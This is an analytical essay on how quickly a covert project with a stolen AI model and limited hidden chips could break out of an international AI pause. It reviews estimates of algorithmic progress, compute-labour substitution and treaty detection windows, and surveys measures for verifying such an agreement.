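The 88 per cent is much less certain than the transformer's growing advantage. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and the final set of runs took three days on eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the LSTM curve to runs about 100,000 times larger than the ones they measured. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives a total saving of anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language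 models* (2024), the source of the estimate that efficiency triples each year, also tested whether such exponents had changed over time and found almost no effect. That test used data from published models, which is less suited to isolating the effect than data from controlled experiments.

### What this means for a project with 1,000 chips

A covert project would be fairly large by the standards of this research. The 2023 runs in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10²² operations, which 500 chips could complete in a day. The project would therefore get most of the benefit from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, but it would miss any undiscovered methods that only help in runs larger than it can carry out.

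It also already uses the transformer, so it can't make that saving again. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which save computing power by using only part of the network for each token. As training runs grow, these models appear to become 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with the LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly progress. A country that expects efficiency to keep tripling every year may therefore be counting savings it has already made.

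Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later research in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. If so, a fixed limit on training would hold back AI for longer than MIRI assumes, and governments would have less need to ban research. But MIRI's limit is a million times higher than 10¹⁸, and progress at that scale could be faster.

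Small models have also kept improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's error by a factor of 700, or about two and a half times a year. A project that never had enough chips for a large training run would still have had plenty to discover in those years. But many other people, with far more chips between them, were looking for the same improvements.

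### Why small tests mislead

People who train leading models say that many ideas that work in small experiments work poorly at larger scale. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google as saying this, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

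The rule that Chinchilla replaced, for example, set the wrong balance between model size and training text, partly because it was based on tests of models that were too small. The experiments that corrected it took about 10²³ operations, a hundred times Barnett's halfway point. This correction would have been very hard for a project with eight chips, but one with 500 could have made it in just over a week if it had known what to test.

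Improvements to training data can also fail to carry over from small models to large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment that compared model designs and training texts from 2019 with recent ones, and better text accounted for most of the improvement. But according to research that Forethought cites, filtering out poor text helps small training runs and can hurt very large ones. A covert project could spend months improving its data on small models and then find that the work had not helped the large model it wanted to build.

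Improvements may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time and multiplied the results, which gave a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. The thief would have to test combinations as well as single ideas, which takes more chips.

A small test can also make a good idea look useless. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason at length would have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although it became very important for later models. A thief who relied on small tests would drop such an idea. Better researchers, human or artificial, might guess which ideas deserve a large test, but it is disputed how far judgement can replace experiments.

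The transformer suggests that a thief may not need much computing power to discover important methods. It is the most valuable innovation in the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, yet its inventors tested it on eight older chips whose combined capacity was less than a tenth of one H100's. Its advantage was already visible at that scale. Future methods might be equally easy to spot, but nobody can know this in advance.

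### Catching up is faster than going first

Researchers repeating others' work know that the goal is possible, and often roughly how it was reached. They can also use distillation to train their model on the outputs of the one they want to match. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast this catch-up progress was between 2023 and 2025. For each level of benchmark performance, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. The median rate across the levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is close to 60-fold.

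For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation. But the rates for different performance levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so a few unusual models can greatly change the result. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI settles on 20-fold a year.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives lower figures, though their ranges overlap with MIRI's.

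| Estimate | Yearly fall in the training needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI's overall view, catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The lowest estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training, which have improved models a lot since then. MIRI's estimate includes much of that improvement, as well as the gains from training newer models on older models' answers. But it counts only the computing power used to train the newer model, so a small model that learned from a large one appears to have needed very little.

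Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave two further reasons why its figure might be too high. Developers are more likely to have trained newer models for the benchmarks, and many newer models reason at length before answering, which increases the computing power needed to run them rather than to train them. Both would make newer models look more efficient than they are.

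A tenfold gain in efficiency would take about two years at the threefold rate, nine months at the 20-fold rate and less than seven months at the 60-fold rate. The violator's speed therefore depends heavily on whether it is catching up or going first.

Under a freeze, a violator can catch up only as far as the best permitted model, and stealing that model lets it skip this stage. To go further, it would have to make advances without a better model to learn from or proof that a more efficient method exists. Distillation reduces the computing needed for an existing capability, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't give access to a higher one. The 16-fold to 60-fold rates therefore don't apply to the work that remains after the theft. Even the threefold rate may be too high, since it comes from a period in which the computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year.

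There are two exceptions. First, the leading companies may already have unpublished methods or better models when the freeze begins, and a spy who obtained them would give the violator something to catch up with. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that smaller developers could fall behind if leading companies keep their innovations secret, so those secrets would be worth stealing. Second, under a plan that keeps raising the ceiling, as Plan A does, a covert project could follow behind the legal developers for years.

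### What a covert project could find

The easiest improvement for a project with 1,000 chips would be faster software. The stolen model could write many versions of a program, and the project could check without a long training run that each gave the same results. The project could also train a smaller model to imitate the stolen one, so that its chips could run more copies. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent of the computing to train. Both improvements would free chips for experiments, though neither would give the project a more capable model.

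The project's best way to get a more capable model would probably be to train the stolen one further. It could test ideas on a full-sized model, avoiding many of the false results that come from small ones. This could be especially useful for reinforcement learning, which Forethought thinks works poorly or not at all on models below a certain size. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A thief might therefore be able to improve the model substantially with new data and scored tasks. How much is unclear, because hardly any public data show how quickly these later stages of training improve or how much computing they need. Companies are also spending more on these stages, so this route may not stay cheap.

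Finding new pretraining methods would be slower. If each study used as much computing power as the Chinchilla or multi-token experiments, 500 chips could run between 12 and 45 a year, including failures. If a method's advantage appeared only at 10²⁵ operations, a single test would take all 1,000 chips about a year, so the project could test only about one idea a year.

Plan A's hypothetical covert project, with 500,000 chips, could run the same test in less than a day. It would struggle to keep up with legal training runs, which Forethought expects to reach 10³² operations by 2035 under the plan. One run of that size would take the covert project about 21,000 years, so it couldn't use a method that only worked at that scale, even if the legal developers published it. But Forethought argues that such large runs would make new methods easier to notice and harder for regulators to suppress.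 Some of those methods would probably work in smaller runs, and the covert project could copy them.

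## Whether more research labour can replace experiments, with a worked estimate

A covert project that steals a good model gains a lot of research labour but no chips to test ideas on. If more thinking can make up for missing experiments, the theft could take decades off the project's breakout time. If it can't, most of the model's copies would sit idle until experiments finished. Economists ask a similar question about whether extra workers can make up for a shortage of machines in a factory, and AI researchers have borrowed their formula.

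### A formula for the pace of research

Let *C* be a project's experiment compute and *L* its research labour, both relative to what the leading developers had before the agreement. A project with *C* = 0.05 has a twentieth of their experiment compute. The pace of its research is

*r* = [*a* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

At *r* = 1 the project moves as fast as those developers did. (Eth and Davidson use *r* differently, for the returns to research effort.) The weight *a* sets how much experiments matter compared with labour, and at 0.5 they matter equally. The number ρ sets how easily either can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher.

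When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour gives only a limited gain. A laboratory with enough chips for ten experiments a week could use more researchers to choose better experiments, design them more carefully and stop failures early. But once the ten experiments are as good as they can be, another thousand researchers would add nothing. The pace approaches a ceiling of *C* × *a*^(1/ρ), which depends on the chips but not the labour. With *a* = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is twice *C*, so a project with a twentieth of the chips could never exceed a tenth of the old pace.

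At σ = 1, the limit as ρ goes to 0, the formula becomes *r* = *C*^0.5 × *L*^0.5 when the two inputs matter equally. Research speed then has no ceiling, but multiplying labour alone by 100 makes research only ten times faster. When σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments entirely. At σ = 2, a project with no experiments would still progress at a rate of *L*/4, which is hard to believe of a field as experimental as AI. High values of σ may therefore be realistic for a moderate shortage of chips but not for an extreme one.

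### What four companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations, each of one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

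Whitfill and Wu's method relies on computing power having become much cheaper relative to wages. Suppose it became ten times cheaper. σ would be 1 if companies then used ten times as much of it per employee, and 0.5 if they used about three times as much. They estimate σ at 2.58, so a tenfold fall in the relative price went with a roughly 380-fold rise in research compute per employee. On this evidence, labour and computing power replace each other easily, and a thief could make up for a lack of chips with more research labour.

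But the companies were also training much larger models, and testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted experiments by their size relative to the company's training runs. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, not cheaper, and σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without a matching increase in experiments.

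| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row, a different way of calculating chip prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89. A ceiling exists when the value is below 1, although the data can't distinguish 0.89 from 1.

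The data on research compute are the weakest part of the analysis. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also partly determines the result, because if research compute always follows training compute, the estimated σ will be near zero whatever its true value, unless headcount responded to prices in some other way. The ratio itself is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

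The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the conditions for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only high enough returns to research, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, each discovery would have to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which they find fairly implausible. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doesn't settle which case applies, because it leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute and considers only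 when AI can replace human thinking.

### Why the bottleneck might be weaker

People who expected a strong bottleneck earlier relied on data from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research, no amount of labour would raise its pace above about six times the present level. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI. The table gives the ceilings he calculates for a developer with all its chips, and the equivalent ceilings for a thief with a twentieth as many.

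| σ | ρ | Fastest pace with the old frontier's chips | Fastest pace with a twentieth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson gives most weight to two points. First, AI research can advance by several routes, such as small experiments, better data or better software around existing models, and a shortage of chips blocks progress only if it blocks all of them. Second, low limits on how much extra researchers could speed up progress seem wrong to him. If a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers, they could improve every part of the system, design far better experiments and end bad ones early. A tenfold limit on the speed-up seems implausible to him, and even a thirtyfold limit seems rather low. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between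 −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept the low limit.

Studies of factories also compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could change it by several factors of ten. Under the formula, if a leading developer doubled its research staff and kept the same chips, its pace would rise by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5, 41 per cent at σ = 1 and 46 per cent at σ = 2. Researchers could easily fail to distinguish these values of σ in a study, although the values imply very different results once labour has grown a hundredfold.

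The factory studies count workers but don't account for how good they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

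Much of the dispute concerns the size of the experiments. Davidson points out that researchers need experiments, not chips themselves, and that doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only tests close to the size of the largest training runs count, and those grow along with the models. Davidson answers that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so large tests became scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving. One reader was unconvinced by this history, arguing that a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend half its training budget on 500 tests, each a thousandth of the model's size.

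The same discussion, under a forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, contains a stronger argument against a low σ. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labour grew by three or four. If neither could replace the other, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share isn't shrinking. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula but less so against one that counts large experiments, because the number of large experiments has changed much less.

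The reader also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but with staff who think ten times more slowly and a best researcher only as good as OpenAI's median. If that company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, it would be odd if staff ten times faster than OpenAI's made almost no difference. Someone who thinks large experiments are the bottleneck could reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. Davidson considered this reply but found it fairly implausible, since even the slow company could use extra chips to search automatically for better designs. He called the example probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in large experiments, though not a decisive one. Unlike the slow company, a covert project is short of chips before the theft, and far shorter relative to its labour afterwards.

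Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could gain a factor of 100,000 in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. That forecast is for developers that keep all their chips. At σ = 0.83, if a developer's research could become at most 32 times faster with all its chips, losing 95 per cent of them would lower that limit to 1.6 times.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say they think the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' guesses would have to be very accurate, because the differences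 between 33, 41 and 46 per cent are small.

### Whether AI progress already feeds itself

A thief's research might also accelerate as the stolen model improved itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this is happening at AI companies today. They define an acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues without adding staff or chips from outside. A covert project with a fixed hidden stock of chips is in the same position.

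Their condition multiplies three numbers and checks whether the result exceeds 1.

1. The growth in efficiency that a given growth in research effort produces. They put this at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research effort from each extra point of model capability on Epoch AI's index.
3. The number of points that more efficient methods add, which they put at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

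The second number would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point increase in score, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

The best evidence on actual gains is the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues spread this increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and get about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would strengthen that conclusion. But they also think that the gain per point has been rising, which an average doesn't show. If the last eight points produced the entire fourfold gain, each added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If they only doubled output,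 each added 9 per cent, the same as the average.

Two members of the team, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

AI might also produce only a short spurt of progress, because it helps with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the run would still need half as much as before. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can at most double in speed.

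In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run, well before the returns to spending on people did. The comparison is rough, since the agents' results come from a single run and the human costs from interviews. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low ones. A thief who ran a thousand more copies of a stolen model might just find the same easy improvements repeatedly.

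A covert project could still break out without self-sustaining acceleration. It has a limited amount of work left to do, so a large but constant speedup might be enough.

### Breakout time with and without the theft

This calculation is an illustration, with inputs chosen for simplicity and not taken from any study. Suppose the forbidden capability is three years of algorithmic work away at the old frontier's pace. Before the theft, the covert project has a twentieth of the old frontier's experiment compute (*C* = 0.05) and a tenth of its research labour (*L* = 0.1). The theft raises the project's labour a hundredfold, to ten times that of the old frontier (*L* = 10), but leaves its experiment compute unchanged. Suppose also that experiments and labour matter equally, so *a* = 0.5.

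At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the pace before the theft is 1/(0.5/0.05 + 0.5/0.1), or a fifteenth of the old frontier's. Work that took three years at the old frontier's pace would take 45 years. After the theft the pace is 1/(0.5/0.05 + 0.5/10), just under a tenth of the old frontier's, and the same work takes about 30 years. At σ = 1 the pace after the theft is the square root of 0.05 × 10, about 0.71, and the work takes 4.2 years. The table also shows σ = 0.83, the low end of Davidson's range, and a project with a tenth as many chips.

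| σ | *C* = 0.05, no theft | *C* = 0.05, after theft | *C* = 0.005, no theft | *C* = 0.005, after theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 years | 30 years | 315 years | 300 years |
| 0.83 | 43 years | 8.3 years | 167 years | 50 years |
| 1 | 42 years | 4.2 years | 134 years | 13.4 years |
| 2 | 41 years | 1.05 years | 80 years | 1.15 years |

With the larger stock of chips, breakout without the theft takes between 41 and 45 years whatever the value of σ, because research labour and experiments are about equally scarce and it hardly matters whether one can replace the other. After the theft, breakout takes anywhere from 30 years to one year, depending on σ. People who agree on how long an ordinary covert project would take can therefore disagree widely about how long one with a stolen model would take.

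The elasticity also determines how much a government gains by finding more of the hidden chips. After the theft, a tenfold cut in chips makes breakout ten times slower at σ = 0.5, about three times slower at σ = 1 and only 10 per cent slower at σ = 2. At σ = 0.83 it makes breakout six times slower, the same factor that Plan A uses. Davidson's estimate is thus roughly compatible with Plan A's, although he argues that the bottleneck is weak and Plan A relies on it being strong.

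If σ were zero, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the speed of research would depend only on the scarcer input, and the project with *C* = 0.05 would take 60 years with or without the stolen model.

The result also depends on *a*. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if companies minimise their costs, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research depends on it. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If *a* were therefore two-thirds, the time after the theft at σ = 1 would be about ten years instead of 4.2.

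The hundredfold increase in labour is the most generous assumption. If the theft raised labour only to the old frontier's level (*L* = 1), breakout with the larger stock of chips would take about 32 years at σ = 0.5, 13 at σ = 1 and 8 at σ = 2. The quality of the stolen model matters most if labour can replace experiments, because otherwise even a perfect model would save the thief little time.

### What the estimate leaves out

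The calculation holds the project's labour and experiments constant, but a method that made AI three times as efficient might let the same chips run three times as many experiments and copies of the model. This self-improvement would shorten breakout time.

Ideas also get harder to find, which would lengthen it. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort had to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling, so a project with constant effort would slow over time. The table shows how each change would affect the times after the theft, with *C* = 0.05 and three years' work taken as a 27-fold gain in efficiency.

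| What the calculation includes | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 30 years | 4.2 years | 1.05 years |
| Self-improvement only | 8.8 years | 1.2 years | 4 months |
| Harder ideas only | 238 years | 33 years | 8.3 years |
| Both | 30 years | 4.2 years | 1.05 years |

On these figures the two effects cancel exactly, because each threefold gain in efficiency triples the project's research effort but also triples the effort needed for the next gain. This is the borderline case where Eth and Davidson's measure of returns equals 1. With higher returns, breakout would be faster than in the original calculation, and with lower returns it would be slower. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also allows for limits to software efficiency and for diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, both of which would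 slow a thief down.

At σ = 0.5, nearly all the gain from self-improvement comes from reducing the compute each experiment needs. Running more copies of the model, or better ones, would save only about a month, because the project is already within half a per cent of its ceiling. Whitfill and Wu doubt that better methods would allow more large experiments, since developers also use those methods to train bigger models, which need bigger tests. A covert project might avoid this by aiming for a model of fixed size.

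Breakout would also take longer if the remaining methods needed larger tests than the project could run. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale do need such tests. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that need large tests because they kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for other methods. A project with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

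The final training run always adds time, and extra labour can't shorten it except by finding better methods first, so hidden chips matter even at σ = 2. If the final run takes six months on the larger stock, it would take five years on a stock a tenth the size. Breakout would then take about a year and a half with the larger stock, instead of 1.05 years, and more than six years with the smaller, instead of 1.15.

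Every copy of the stolen model runs on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. If half of the project's experiment compute had to run the model, the times after the theft would rise from 30 to 60 years at σ = 0.5 and from 4.2 to six years at σ = 1, but would hardly change at σ = 2. The model might need more than half. Suppose the old frontier employed 2,000 researchers, so that *L* = 10 means the work of 20,000. If the model needs ten million tokens to match a day of one researcher's work, replacing all 20,000 takes about 2,200 chips at the speed DeepSeek reached and 56,000 at the speed of the H200 test. If it needs 100 million tokens, replacing them takes more than 550,000 chips at the H200 speed, which is more than Plan A's covert project has in total.

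The model would also have to do at least 99 per cent of the work to raise labour a hundredfold. If the project's staff had to do 5 per cent of the work, perhaps choosing experiments and judging results, labour could rise at most twentyfold, to *L* = 2. Breakout would then take about 31 years at σ = 0.5, 9.5 years at σ = 1 and 4.5 years at σ = 2.

The estimate understates the value of the theft itself. Both columns assume the same three years of remaining work, but a project without the stolen model would start further behind. If it started seven months further behind, its breakout time at σ = 0.5 would be 54 years instead of 45, and the theft would save 24 years instead of 15.

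## Whether a violation would be detected and answered in time

A breakout time of one year is long enough if other governments would discover the violation within three months and could stop it in another three, but not if discovery alone takes 14 months. Governments have to act within the response window, the time between a violation's detection and its success, and detection is only the first step. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

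Discovery depends partly on luck, so inspectors are more likely to find a covert project the longer it runs. Suppose they are equally likely to find it in any month and take 31 months on average, as in one of Gan's examples. They would almost certainly find a project that needed 30 years. They would find one that needed 4.2 years about 80 per cent of the time, and one that needed just over a year only a third of the time. These three breakout times come from the worked estimate and differ only because of the assumption about how easily labour could replace experiments.

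### How warning time shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have agreed to pause AI research. The leader has an automated coder, and the follower is six months behind. Neither improves its models, but both keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes its research, and Gan calculates how long it needs to reach the level of the leader's paused model.

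The follower's progress each month is

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader. It closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 per cent. At first diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

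catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*,

where *u* is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If *u* is 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the lag.

Gan took both the six-month and the 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from data, and chose a diffusion rate that fits them.

Chips double every six months in the model. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause starts with more chips and catches up sooner, even though neither country's AI models have changed. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts after one year of the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

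A fixed standard for detection therefore goes out of date. Suppose inspectors commit to finding any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader about six weeks before they found out.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan also works out when each country would choose to comply. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country resumes work and both race again. Complying is therefore better if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout before it succeeds.

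The less time inspectors have to detect a violation, the more monitoring they need for the same chance of detecting it. But each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it won't accept monitoring whose burden exceeds that gain. In the example, this limits monitoring to a level that yields 0.056 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months on average.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Would both countries pay? |
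|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The burden of deterrence reaches the limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, at least one country would do better without the agreement.

Small changes can shift this date by many months. If the leader needs a month to resume its work after a discovery, the agreement can last only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement can't begin. Verified safety research by both countries, which makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, extends the agreement to month 25.5.

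If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which leaves less time to detect and answer a violation. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they could reach an agreement, because they would then need only 3.45 months of warning.

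The calibration is illustrative, and Gan warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs depend on the values placed on survival and strategic control, and no evidence guides those values. The shrinking catch-up time is a more robust result because it follows from any growth in the follower's research capacity during the pause.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains something important by passing the leader's paused model. In the main example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause does pass it, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. For the breakout to be worthwhile, the follower's temporary lead would have to be useful in itself.

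### What a theft would change

Gan doesn't consider theft, but the equations allow an inference about it. The calculations in this part extend the model and are not Gan's.

If the follower steals the leader's paused model, it matches the leader's capability at once, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to zero. If passing the leader is what counts, inspectors then have no time to detect the breakout, and no amount of monitoring will deter it. Stealing an older model that closes only half the gap would still leave about eight months of catch-up time in the simplified version. This theft saves less than half the time because it skips the part of the gap that diffusion would have closed fastest.

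But the forbidden capability usually lies beyond the paused model, and there the follower has nobody to copy. Suppose it lies as far ahead as the leader would have gone in its first year at full speed. If the theft happens *d* months into the pause, the follower then needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12) ÷ *κ*) months,

where *κ* is its research capacity relative to the leader's. For the follower in Gan's main example, *κ* is 0.131.

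| Follower's research capacity (*κ*) | Theft at the start of the pause | Theft after 12 months | Theft after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.131 | 37 months | 27 months | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |

Without the theft, the follower in the first row would need about 39, 29 and 21 months, so stealing the model saves only about two months. The saving is small because the follower would otherwise spend its early months catching up, when it has the fewest chips, and could quickly make up for that time later.

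The theft would matter much more if it also raised *κ*, the follower's capacity. In Gan's model, a six-month lead in capability makes research only about 14 per cent faster. But if the stolen model raised *κ* from 0.131 to 0.5, a theft at month 12 would leave 12 months of warning instead of 27. Whether it could raise *κ* that much depends on how far extra labour can replace experiments.

These times also assume that the follower's number of chips keeps doubling. If the follower could add no chips after the pause began, the 37 months in the first row would become 11 years. Gan is therefore too pessimistic about how quickly the warning time would shrink for a covert project with a fixed stock of chips.

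### Finding a secret data centre

Scher reviews 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. Twelve of them apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and automated reviews of their code. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop capable models, methods and data from spreading. The remaining eight apply to covert projects:

- protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers
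- intelligence gathering on people and organisations already under suspicion
- intelligence gathering to identify new suspects
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public orders from national leaders that nobody may take part
- lie detection
- sting operations

Most of these measures have precedents. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use a similar one in an AI treaty. The evidence for lie detection is poor, and Scher would use it only to prompt further investigation.

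Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A violator can run both the stolen model and its experiments there, and most of the other 20 measures work only on declared organisations and chips. These measures would still limit what a covert project could do with its results. For example, if inspectors review the methods behind every large training run at a declared site, a violator can't easily use that site to scale up a method it discovered in secret.

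Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing eight proposals for AI agreements. They divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The first two remain feasible even if a violation requires much less computing power than it does now. Inspectors can shut down a monitored site, and so few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production. Finding undeclared chips becomes infeasible first, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. The eight proposals nevertheless focus mostly on chips that inspectors already monitor.

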